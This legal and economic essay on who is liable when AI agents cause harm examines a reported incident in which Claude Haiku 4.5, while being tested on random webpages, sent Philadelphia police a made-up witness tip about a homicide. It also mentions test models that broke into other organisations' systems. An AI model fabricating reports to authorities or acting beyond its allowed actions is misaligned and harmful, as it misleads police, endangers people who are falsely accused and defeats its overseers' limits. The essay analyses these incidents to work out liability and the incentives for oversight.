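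Using software does not protect a user who tells an AI agent to break into a computer system. Courts have long convicted people who commit crimes through an "innocent agent", such as an adult who sends a child to steal a purse. The adult is guilty even though the child is not, and courts can reach that result without a legal fiction about the child's mind.

The wholesaler may have a contract claim if the photographer accepted its terms, because breach of contract normally does not require intent. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they had to check for permission at every site they visit. An agent increases this risk because it can visit hundreds of sites an hour, and its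 user will not read their terms.

### A false tip that nobody meant to send

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a harder case because no user had asked for anything involving the police. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on random webpages. The test instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

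The model wrote as if it were a witness: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The webpage contained no description of the killer. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, more than two months later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar incidents as having had "minimal real-world impact". Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports more serious incidents that summer, in which models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

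In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who wrote the model's tip without having seen anyone would be guilty, but the model is not a person, and the law does not recognise it as knowing anything. The engineers had not chosen the webpage and did not see the tip. The Singapore court in *Quoine* looked at what the programmer knew, but that approach would not supply the required knowledge here, because the people who set up the test knew nothing about this case.

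Anthropic is a legal person, and one could reasonably say that it sent the tip, since the model was its tool. American courts sometimes combine what different employees know and treat it as the company's knowledge. But in July no employee knew about the tip, so there was no knowledge to combine. By September 28 Anthropic knew that it had sent the police something false, but learning later that a statement was false is different from knowing it at the time. It seems, then, that nobody knowingly made a false report.

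Negligence law doesn't require knowledge. Many webpages have forms, so a company that lets a model perform tasks on random pages should expect it to submit some forms. Anthropic could easily have used copies of the pages or blocked all submissions. In California, Assembly Bill 316 would stop it from defending a claim by arguing that the model acted autonomously. But the claimant must have suffered a loss that negligence law covers, and here the tip went to spam. Even if detectives had spent a week on it, the police would have had trouble recovering the cost, because American courts often refuse to let public bodies charge for their ordinary services.

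If the model had named a man who lived on the street, and the police had arrested him and held him for two days, he would have suffered a real harm. But American courts generally do not hold an informant liable for an arrest that results from an honest mistake, because that would discourage witnesses. The man would usually have to show that the informant knew the tip was false. Anthropic could therefore avoid compensating him even if it had been careless, while a neighbour who wrote the same words knowing they were false would have to pay.

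### Judging the people behind the system

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School regard AI programs as acting for the people who design, deploy and use them. If liability depends on intention and the program has none, those people might escape liability by using it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, which depend on how someone behaved rather than what they were thinking.

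They describe two kinds of rule. One requires the people behind the system to take reasonable care, or holds them strictly liable. The other presumes that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

A duty of care would give the arrested man a good claim, because he could point to the missing rule about forms. It would also require changing the law on informants, at least for companies whose software contacts the police. That change seems justified, because courts protect honest witnesses to encourage people who may have seen something to come forward, and that reason doesn't apply to a test program.

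Presuming intent is less satisfactory. A false accusation may have been a foreseeable result of letting the model fill in random forms, but so were thousands of harmless submissions. Saying that Anthropic intended the accusation would treat carelessness as deliberate lying. If the aim is to compensate the man for a careless test, the law can require care without presuming that anyone meant to harm him.

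*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, also applies existing doctrines to the people behind an AI system, and it proposes attributing intent by weighing five factors. A list of factors is useful when a developer, a deployer and a user each shaped what an agent did. In the Philadelphia case, one company had all three roles, and the difficulty was that nobody there had the necessary state of mind. The arrested man still loses if the factors are only evidence of what somebody actually intended. If they allow a court to attribute an intention that nobody had, they create a legal fiction, and a firm may find it hard to predict when a court will apply it.

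### The system's design as evidence

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people who built and ran it. The paper calls this approach a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the AI to the human choices behind it. Corporate personhood, by contrast, is "opaque" because it often stops a claimant from holding the people behind the company liable.

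They would have a court examine three features of the system, each standing in for a part of legal fault:

- Its goals, as evidence of what its makers intended.
- Its ability to predict outcomes, as evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- Its safety design, as evidence of whether they took enough care.

If a developer trains a system by rewarding it for getting around copyright protection, the reward is direct evidence that the developer wanted infringement. A developer that rewards a system for keeping users engaged by any means has a vaguer aim. If that system produces harmful material, Mukherjee and Chang would look for recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent.

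Courts already use carmakers' internal risk studies as evidence that the companies knew about a danger, and an AI system's records can serve the same purpose. If an agent's log shows that it flagged a plan as probably illegal before carrying it out, the jury should see the log, but it still has to decide whether anybody read the warning. If nobody did, the warning is good evidence of poor supervision but weak evidence of intent.

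The second feature can be too broad. Mukherjee and Chang include in it the "embedded knowledge" in a model's training data, and argue that a developer who trains a model on material describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. But developers train large models on much of the public internet, which describes almost every risk. If training on such material were enough, any of these developers could have foreseen almost any risk, and foreseeability would no longer separate careful developers from careless ones.

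An AI agent can pursue a lawful goal and produce an unlawful result. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms learned to charge more than a competitive market would allow, without communicating with each other. Laws against price-fixing generally require an agreement, and the algorithms' goal shows only that their owners wanted profits, as any business does.

In the Philadelphia test, Anthropic had given the model no goal that involved deceiving the police, and had told it not to submit anything destructive. Under this approach, a court would probably find no intent but some evidence of carelessness, because Anthropic had banned only destructive submissions rather than all submissions. The main strength of the approach is that this finding accurately describes what happened. That finding does not help the arrested man if the law still requires him to prove knowledge.

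### Rhode Island presumes a state of mind

In 2025, Rhode Island Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson proposed to solve his problem directly by sponsoring Senate Bill 358 and its House counterpart (Rhode Island General Assembly, *H 5224*, 2025). Gu said they were concerned about accidental harm, when a system "does something harmful that the user never intended" (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025).

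Under the House text, a developer is strictly liable if its AI injures a non-user through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult "of sound mind" had done it. The bill does not cover defamation.

When a tort requires a state of mind, the court imagines a natural person who took similar actions in similar circumstances. If that person would probably have had the required state of mind, the law presumes that the AI had it too. The developer may offer evidence to rebut the presumption, but cannot plead that AI systems are "incapable of having mental states".

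It could still argue about the circumstances. If the police form had been part of a training exercise, for example, a person filling it in might have thought no real officer would read it. In the Philadelphia case, a person who had seen nothing but wrote "I recall seeing someone" would have known this was untrue, so the presumption would apply.

The developer escapes strict liability if it proves that the AI met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. It also escapes if the injury came from a "capabilities failure", where the AI performed worse than its user wanted but a person who did the same would have committed no wrong. This probably covers an AI security guard that misses a burglar whom an attentive human guard would also have missed.

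The Senate bill had the same main features, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). A committee held it for further study on March 18, 2025, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead from June 20. The next year, Carson and others introduced a broader version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). A committee held that bill for further study on March 26, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

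| | 2025 House bill | 2026 House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and versions of them | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | People other than the user | Anyone injured |
| When the developer is not strictly liable | The user, or a firm that modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | One of them intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
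| Effect of proving a defence | Ends strict liability | Ends all liability, including under existing law |

The last change could leave victims much worse off. Suppose a developer releases software it knows has a dangerous flaw, and the software injures someone while performing no worse than a careful human would have. The victim could still sue the developer for its own carelessness under the 2025 bill, but under the 2026 bill the developer's defence would defeat that claim as well.

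TechNet (2026), a technology industry group that also opposed California's Assembly Bill 316, told Rhode Island legislators that strict liability would remove developers' incentive to invest in safety. This argument is unconvincing. A developer that pays for every injury saves money by preventing injuries, and the Rhode Island bill would excuse a developer whose AI behaves as carefully as a person. TechNet's stronger argument was that general-purpose models perform so many functions that it may be unclear which human job to compare them with.

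It also called the presumed state of mind an "unworkable legal fiction", because AI systems generate outputs from statistical patterns and have no intent, knowledge or purpose. The bill works whether or not an AI has a mind, so its sponsors did not need to deny this. It also makes little difference to the arrested man whether the words that led to his arrest were malicious. But in civil law, intent may also allow punitive damages, and many insurance policies exclude harm that the policyholder intended. If a court extended the fiction to insurance, an insurer might refuse to pay and the man could end up with less. A court that followed *Fowler* would use the fiction only to award compensation, but it would be safer for the bill to state that limit.

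Both versions assume that the developer and the user are different parties, but on the Philadelphia facts Anthropic was both. If Anthropic, as the user, could reasonably have anticipated that the model would submit a false form, the 2025 bill would not make it strictly liable as the developer. The man would have to sue under the ordinary law, which requires him to prove knowledge. The more carelessly Anthropic ran the test, the weaker his claim under the bill would be. The sponsors could fix this by applying the exception only when the user is not the developer.

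### Making the AI a legal person

Another possibility is to make the AI itself the defendant. Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) describes legal personhood as the capacity to have legal rights and duties. Companies have this capacity too. The book mostly considers more predictable software, such as shopping websites, and Mukherjee and Chang read it as ultimately cautious about personhood for AI.

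Supporters of legal personality for AI argue that it would fill liability gaps. Under Alicia Lai's version, an AI would resemble a limited liability company and have to carry insurance for its victims, while its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. Others point out that a legislature could grant only some of the rights and duties of legal personality, letting an AI own money and be sued without giving it the right to vote. The European Parliament once recommended exploring "electronic persons" status for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea.

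Roman law offers a loose precedent. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with. If a deal went wrong, the other party could recover from the master up to the value of the fund, or the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal. An AI agent with a compulsory fund could work similarly, and third parties would at least know how much money was available.

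The main objection is that developers would use the AI to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that electronic persons could become a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibility. Nobody can imprison an AI, and it has only the money its creators give it. Suppose the agent that got the man arrested had a fund of $10,000 and his losses came to $60,000. Under Lai's scheme, he could not recover the remaining $50,000 from a developer that had merely been careless.

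Making an AI a legal person would not supply the missing state of mind either. A company has no mind, so the law usually treats what its employees knew or intended as the company's own knowledge or intent. An AI would have no employees, so a court would still need a presumption like Rhode Island's. If the aim is to compensate victims, a legislature can require the developer or deployer to carry insurance without making the AI a legal person.

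### Why feigned intent is harder to defend in criminal law

A judgment for damages moves a loss from one party to another. The party that pays can insure against it or raise its prices, but nobody can insure against going to prison. A conviction also condemns the defendant. When a court convicts someone of lying to the police, it declares that they lied, and if the conviction rests on a legal fiction and nobody lied, that declaration is false.

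The US Constitution also limits such fictions. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a trial judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held this instruction unconstitutional because jurors could have taken it to relieve the prosecution of its duty to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The presumption that Ayres and Balkin describe is very similar, so a prosecutor probably could not use it against an engineer. Rhode Island's bill avoids the problem by applying its presumption only to civil claims.

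Criminal law holds companies responsible for other people's intentions. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for what its employees had done. But in such cases a real person usually has the guilty mind, and the law attributes it to the employer. If the law invents an AI's intention and then attributes it to a company, nobody has the guilty mind that is supposed to justify the punishment.

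Britain's rules for self-driving cars deliberately exclude offences that require knowledge or intent from the traffic infractions a car can commit. For an infraction, the company faces regulatory penalties rather than a conviction, which seems right when nobody there meant the car to break the law.

Legislatures have also created offences that require no intent, such as selling contaminated food. The penalties are usually modest, and a conviction doesn't imply that the seller lied. A similar law could fine companies for letting their software submit false reports to the police, whether or not they intended it. This would give companies a reason to block such reports, but it might be harsh on a company that had taken every sensible precaution, so the law should probably include a defence of reasonable care.

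Another option is to punish people for what they do once they actually know. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A legislature could require a company to notify the police within 48 hours of discovering that its software has sent them false information, and make it an offence to knowingly withhold the news. The prosecution would then have to prove only what the company's staff knew and when.

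## What the rules do to oversight, compared

Criminal law can punish people for what they knew, but most of the rules on AI agents and their predecessors determine only who pays. Whether such a rule makes anyone watch an agent more closely depends on whom it holds liable, how much that party can lose, and what it could have done to prevent the harm.

| Rule | What it feigns | Who is named | For what purpose | Can they rebut it? | Who finally pays | Main gap |
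|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 388 | The driver's carelessness was the owner's | Vehicle's owner | Damages for people a borrower injures | By disproving permission | Owner or its insurer | Most hired cars, since 2005 |
| New South Wales, section 5.2 | The owner or driver was at fault | Owner or driver | Damages after a no-fault accident | By showing that somebody was at fault | Motorists, through premiums | Drivers who crash alone |
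| Texas, 2025 | The software operated the car | The software | Traffic law, and perhaps more | No | Owner or authorization holder, for tickets only | Victims who cannot prove a defect |
| Britain, 2024 Act | The person in the seat is the driver | User-in-charge | Duties other than the driving itself | No | User-in-charge | Users who cannot prove that an alert failed |
| Britain, 2018 Act | The insurer did wrong, in claims for a death | Insurer | Compensation when a car crashes while driving itself | No | Premium payers, unless the insurer recovers the money | Uninsured cars and cars that need monitoring |
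| US truck-leasing rule | The carrier controls the truck | Carrier | Responsibility to the public | Courts disagree | Carrier, its insurer or the truck's owner | Losses above the carrier's insurance |
| UN model law, article 7 | The order was the user's own act | The system's user | Contracts | Sometimes, if the other side should have spotted the error | User | Users whose supplier has limited its liability |
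| EU product directive | A firm that rebrands or substantially alters a product made it | That firm | Damage from defects | A firm that altered the product can show the defect lay elsewhere | That firm, or the maker of a faulty component | Purely financial losses |
| Missouri House substitute (failed) | AI is never sentient | Deployer or user | Any harm the AI causes | No | Deployer or user | Deployers without money or insurance |
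| Rhode Island, 2025 House bill (failed) | The AI had the state of mind a person would have had | Developer | Civil claims by non-users | Yes | Developer | Developers that were also the user |
| California, Assembly Bill 316 | Nothing | Nobody | Barring one defence | Not applicable | Whoever the victim proves liable | Victims of a careful defendant |

### What a designated party will spend

Economists treat oversight as something a party buys. Let x be the amount of oversight, c(x) its cost, p(x) the chance of harm and h the size of the harm. The total cost to society is c(x) + p(x)h, and it is lowest where

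−p′(x)h = c′(x).

The left side is the expected harm that a little more oversight prevents, and the right side is what that oversight costs. The minus sign is there because more oversight lowers the chance of harm. A party that has to pay for all the harm weighs the same harm and costs as society, so it stops spending at the right point. But a party whose assets w are smaller than h can lose only w, so it stops too soon, where −p′(x)w = c′(x).

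Suppose a fuel depot lets an AI agent control its valves. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will release enough fuel to do $10 million of damage to neighbouring farms, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year. The depot could pay someone $50,000 a year to review the agent's planned valve changes, which would halve the risk and reduce the expected harm by $100,000 a year. If the law makes the depot liable and the depot can pay $10 million, it will buy the review, because doing so saves it $50,000 a year on average.

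If the law names only the shift supervisor, who has $1 million, the review reduces the supervisor's expected loss from $20,000 to $10,000, so the supervisor would not pay $50,000 for it. With these figures, a designated party needs more than $5 million before the review is worth buying.

The review might also do less good than assumed here, because experiments show that people who watch a reliable machine miss many of its rare failures.

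### Getting the developer to act

The agent's developer may have a better option. Suppose it could spend $20,000 a year on a software check that cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5%, and that the depot's review would halve the remaining risk.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Depot's review | $50,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $150,000 |
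| Developer's check | $20,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Both | $70,000 | 0.25% | $25,000 | $95,000 |

The developer's check alone is the best choice. A rule that holds the depot liable can still lead to it, because the depot can pay the developer to install the check. The depot's costs would fall from $150,000 with the review to $50,000 with the check, so it would pay up to $100,000 for something that costs the developer $20,000. The two should reach a deal unless bargaining is very expensive or the depot cannot tell whether the developer has installed the check.

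If the law makes the supervisor liable instead, the parties would not reach a deal. The check would reduce the supervisor's expected loss from $20,000 to $5,000, so the supervisor would pay at most $15,000 for it.

Recourse can lead the developer to install the check without a contract. Suppose the depot does no review but, after paying the farmers, can recover its money from the developer by proving that the software was defective. If such claims always succeeded, the check would save the developer $150,000 a year. The developer will therefore install it if the depot's chance of success is above about 13%, assuming the developer could pay $10 million. If the depot already does the review, the check has less risk left to remove, and the chance of success has to be above about 27%.

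Recourse does not help if the designated party is poor. A supervisor who has paid $1 million can recover only $1 million from the developer, so the check saves the developer only $15,000 a year even if every claim succeeds. That is less than the $20,000 the check costs, so the developer does not install it and the farmers still bear the risk. If the rule named the developer directly, the developer would install the check as long as it had more than about $1.3 million to lose.

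### When the party named cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis of defendants who cannot pay in full. It shows that they engage in too much risky activity and take too little care. A company with $1 million would run the depot's agent without any review if the agent earned it more than $20,000 a year, even though the agent would do an expected $200,000 of damage.

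Shavell found that negligence liability reduces the problem of inadequate care, because a party that takes proper care owes nothing. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely. In the depot example, the review would remove the whole 2% risk of losing one's assets under negligence, instead of half of it. Anyone with more than $2.5 million would then buy the review, compared with $5 million under strict liability, but the supervisor still would not.

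That advantage depends partly on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis of his model, finds that strict liability produces more care if care costs money. The depot example is simpler than either model because the only choice is whether to buy one review. Paying cash for the review leaves its buyer with less to lose later, which lowers the $5 million threshold to $4.95 million and leaves the other unchanged.

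People with few assets also have little reason to insure. Full insurance would cost the supervisor at least $200,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would go toward damages the supervisor could not have paid anyway.

A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell showed that the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. If the insurer can check whether the depot does the review, it can charge $100,000 with the review and $200,000 without it. Even a company with $1 million will then buy the review, provided it can afford the premium. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves nothing by doing the review.

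That can be worse than having no insurance. Suppose a $5,000 alarm would also halve the risk. An uninsured company with $1 million would buy the alarm to save $10,000 in expected losses, but a fully insured company whose insurer cannot see the alarm would not.

The law could instead require anyone who runs such an agent to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out some firms that should be allowed to operate. A depot with $3 million in assets can afford the $200,000 of harm it is expected to do each year, but a law requiring $10 million would shut it down.

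### Employers, contractors and control

Another remedy is to also hold a richer party liable, such as an employer or a parent company. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, argued that this makes almost no difference if the employee can pay and contracts are cheap to write, because the employer and employee can agree between themselves on who bears the loss, whichever of them the law holds liable.

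If the employee cannot pay, the employer and employee both gain by leaving the liability with the employee. At the depot, $9 million of the damage would go unpaid, so the depot and the supervisor together save 2% of that, or $180,000 a year, at the farmers' expense. The depot could share the saving with the supervisor through higher pay. The saving also makes the business look cheaper to run than it is, so the depot and its competitors expand too far.

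Vicarious liability removes this saving by making the depot pay. Sykes argued that the rule's effect on care depends on how easily the employer can see what the employee does. If the depot can check easily, it can order the supervisor to review the valve changes and dismiss anyone who doesn't. Checking should often be easy with AI agents, because software can log every action and approval. Sykes's test was what an employer could observe at a worthwhile cost, whether or not it does so, which means a depot could not weaken the case for making it liable by switching off the logs.

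If the depot cannot see whether the supervisor is paying attention, it has to rely on rewards for safe years and penalties for leaks. But it cannot add to the penalty for a supervisor who would already lose everything in a large leak. Vicarious liability could even reduce care slightly if it led employers to cut wages, because employees would then have less to lose. Sykes thought this effect would rarely, if ever, outweigh the benefits.

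He also pointed out that an employer can punish a small mistake more heavily than a court can, since a court cannot award more than the victim lost. This could be valuable with AI agents, because a depot can discipline someone for approving a valve change that spilled ten litres, even though a spill that small would hardly be worth a lawsuit.

The traditional rule makes firms liable for employees but not for independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that this discourages firms from controlling the people who work for them, even where control is the best way to prevent accidents. It also encourages firms to hire contractors who cannot pay damages. The depot could hire a contractor with $1 million to operate its valves. That contractor would run the same agent without the review and charge less than one that expected to pay for its leaks.

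Texas's Chapter 644A addresses the first of these problems for truckers by stopping safety measures from counting as evidence of employment, but it does not address the second. A rule that holds whoever deploys an AI agent liable could have the same weakness if a firm can choose a nearly penniless company to be the deployer.

### Strict designation or an excuse for good oversight

A legislature that wants to make the depot liable has to decide whether good oversight should be a defence. Suppose the developer's check is unavailable and the agent is worth $120,000 a year to the depot.

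Under strict designation, the depot pays for any leak, however careful it was. Its cheapest option is to do the review, which brings its total costs to $150,000. That is more than the agent is worth, so the depot goes back to human operators. If the law excuses a depot that does the review, the depot pays only the $50,000 for the review and keeps the agent at a profit of $70,000. The farmers bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm, and society is $30,000 worse off than without the agent.

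Both rules lead a solvent depot to take the right amount of care if it uses the agent, but only strict designation also leads it to consider whether to use the agent at all.

An excuse also depends on whether the court can tell good oversight from bad. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about whether companies' internal compliance systems work. Companies therefore have a reason to set up cosmetic systems, which reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. The article's review of the evidence suggests that many have done so. If a $5,000 certificate satisfied the court as well as the $50,000 review, the depot would buy the certificate and the risk would stay at 2%. Under strict designation, the certificate would not reduce the depot's liability, so the depot would have no reason to buy it.

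Strict designation has a different weakness. Monitoring helps a firm prevent wrongdoing, but it also creates evidence against the firm. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) takes this point from earlier work by Jennifer Arlen. Suppose that keeping logs of the agent's actions would help the depot prevent half the leaks, but would also raise the chance that farmers can trace a leak to the depot from 40% to 90%.

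Without logs, the depot expects to pay 40% of $200,000, or $80,000 a year. With logs, it expects to pay 90% of $100,000, or $90,000 a year. The depot would therefore refuse the logs even if they were free, although they would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year.

Kraakman describes three ways to correct this, which he and Arlen proposed for crimes and deliberate wrongs. The law can stop the firm's own monitoring from being used against it, reduce the penalty to offset the greater risk of detection, or combine strict liability with a separate penalty for failing to monitor. The third seems best for AI agents because it preserves victims' evidence and compensation. At the depot, an expected penalty of just over $10,000 a year for keeping no logs would be enough. California's employment regulations do something similar by requiring employers to keep data from automated decision systems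 and letting a failure to test count against them.

The law can hold the firm and the employee to different standards. Kraakman reports a proposal by Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell to make firms strictly liable for the harm they cause and employees liable only for negligence. Under this proposal, Uber would have been liable for the death in the Tempe crash regardless of what Rafaela Vasquez did, and she would have been liable only for her own inattention.

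Strict designation is harder to justify for public bodies. A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes may stop using the agent, but a benefits office that pays damages out of taxes faces no such market pressure. Kraakman notes that making a public body pay might lead it to do too much or too little, so a rule based on reasonable care may suit it better.

### Evidence on precautions

The best evidence on how liability rules affect oversight comes from studies of pollution and oil. No study cited here measures how a liability rule changes the oversight of AI agents, and the evidence on the Graves Amendment concerns leasing rather than accidents.

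Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when parent companies became less likely to be held liable for their subsidiaries. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's toxic site only if it directly operated the site. Before that, some appeals courts had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it, while others already used a narrow test. Akey and Appel compared plants in the regions under each approach before and after the decision. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, and their comparisons included plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

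Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were taking less care rather than producing more. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

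This is good evidence that making a richer company liable increases precautions, and it is relevant to proposals to attribute an algorithm's acts to a company with the power to control it. After *Bestfoods*, a parent could avoid liability as an operator by staying out of the plant's operations, which gave it a reason not to supervise them. A study summarised in the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* found that each extra corporate layer was associated with a 39% increase in the toxicity of emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier plants may be more likely to put them in subsidiaries.

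From 2001, Texas required oil drillers to insure against damage they could not otherwise pay for. Because the state phased in the rule, Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) could compare firms' behaviour. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small ones, and those with poor environmental records were more likely to leave. Among small firms, environmental results improved substantially and production fell. According to the summary in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the change, while large drillers behaved much as before.

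The large drillers are a useful comparison because they could already pay for the damage they caused. The rule changed the behaviour of firms that could not pay. Most of the small firms' lost production moved to larger firms with better records, which suggests the small firms had been competing partly by leaving others to pay for their accidents.

North Dakota later increased the bonds that oil companies must post against future costs. Lange and Redlinger (2018), in *Effects of Stricter Environmental Regulations on Resource Development*, compared the state with neighbouring Montana and found no detectable effect on total drilling or production, although smaller operators produced less and left. If AI follows the same pattern, compulsory insurance would drive out some small deployers without reducing the use of agents much overall. Small deployers would object, and some of them would be careful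 firms that insurers could not distinguish from careless ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether greater liability leads firms to hand hazardous work to contractors. A study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins attributed a rise of roughly 20% in the number of small American corporations to firms trying to avoid liability for such work. But big oil companies took on a larger share of shipping after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, when Congress greatly expanded liability for spills and many states made it unlimited. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that their share of crude oil shipped between American ports rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and stayed above 60% until at least 1996. Industry observers had expected them to leave the business to small carriers with old ships and no money.

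Brooks explains this by the chance that an oil company would have to pay for its carrier's spill anyway. The same reasoning applies to the depot. If it runs the agent itself and does the review, its costs are $150,000 a year. If it hires the contractor with $1 million and cannot see whether the contractor does a review, the contractor's expected damages are $20,000 a year, and another $180,000 goes unpaid. Hiring the contractor is cheaper only if the depot has less than about a 72% chance of having to pay the unpaid part. If the harm doubles to $20 million, that figure falls to about 61%, because a careless contractor would leave more damages unpaid that the depot might owe.

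Higher damages therefore encourage a firm to keep risky work in-house if it is likely to be held liable for its contractors, and to outsource it if not. Most of the rise in the oil companies' share came in a single year, so other changes in the industry may have contributed. But the outsourcing that observers had predicted did not happen.

### Insurance for AI agents

A rule that makes a solvent firm liable may still leave victims without full compensation if the firm's insurance does not cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for professional and management liability policies, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. A policy that doesn't mention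 AI may still cover an agent's mistakes, so coverage depends on the wording of each deployer's policy.

Suppose the depot has $3 million and a $10 million insurance policy with a generative AI exclusion. If a language model runs the agent, the insurer will probably refuse to pay for a leak, and the farmers can collect only the $3 million. A deeming rule might not change that. If a statute deemed the depot's manager to have opened the valve, the depot could argue that a person caused the leak, so the exclusion did not apply. The insurer would answer that the fiction exists to help the farmers and does not rewrite the policy, and a court that followed *Fowler* would probably agree.

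Britain avoids this problem for self-driving cars by limiting what an insurer can exclude.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass.

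An audit gives the insurer some of the information that Shavell's model requires. It could turn into the kind of paperwork that *Organizational Misconduct* criticises, but an insurer, unlike a court, loses its own money if it accepts a worthless certificate. A greater problem is that an agent can change after the audit, when its developer updates the model or its deployer gives it access to new accounts. An insurer that could read the agent's logs during the year would know much more and could raise the premium before a leak.

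Insurers also need to know how often agents cause harm, but they have little past data. The same model may run in thousands of businesses, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a week, whereas most car crashes happen independently of each other. Requiring every deployer to insure could therefore fail if insurers won't sell enough cover. Some American car rental firms said they couldn't buy enough under unlimited owner liability.

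### What leads to misplaced fault, and what leads to gaps

Rules misplace fault most often when they designate a party by something easy to see, such as owning the car or sitting in it, and that party cannot change how the machine behaves. In Texas, the private owner gets the ticket for a turn that only the developer could have prevented. Sharon Faulkner's rental firm was liable for a driver it had never dealt with. In the EU, a warehouse company that packs and posts a foreign robot may have to pay for faults in code it has never seen.

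Making the liable party easy to identify is still useful, because victims need to know whom to sue. The visible party is sometimes the right one to hold liable, depending on whether it could easily have taken a precaution itself, as the Leipzig firm with the file-tidying agent could, or could have got the developer to take one.

The problem is worse if someone else controls the evidence. The British user-in-charge who missed an alert because of a broken speaker has to prove the fault from data the company controls. A deployer whose agent runs on a developer's servers may be in the same position, and its chance of recovering money from the developer could easily fall below the 13% needed to get the depot's software check installed.

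Liability gaps also have other causes. Some rules name a party that owns nothing, as Texas does when it makes the software the operator. Others make a party liable only for someone else's wrongdoing, so they fail when nobody did wrong. Under New York's owner rule, for example, the victim gets nothing if the driver crashed because of a heart attack. New South Wales closed this gap for bystanders.

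The law also leaves gaps when it makes the right party liable for too little money or too few kinds of loss. American trucking rules name a carrier that may have only $750,000 of insurance, and the EU directive would not cover savings that an agent lost in bad trades. Texas's 2017 rule left a similar gap because it named an owner who could often have paid, but only for the purposes of traffic law.

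Rules that avoid one of these problems often cause the other. California's rule rarely misplaces fault, but it leaves victims uncompensated when the defendant was careful. Missouri's bill would have compensated those victims by making the deployer pay, even if the deployer had no way to prevent the harm.

Britain's insurance rule is unusual because it deliberately makes the insurer liable, even though the insurer does not drive the car or write its software and could not have prevented the crash. This does little damage because nobody treats the payment as a judgment on the insurer's conduct, and the insurer can pursue the developer. The insurer also has many similar claims to learn from, so it should win more often than a Leipzig firm trying to recover €2,800 from a company abroad, though its chances still depend on getting the car's data.
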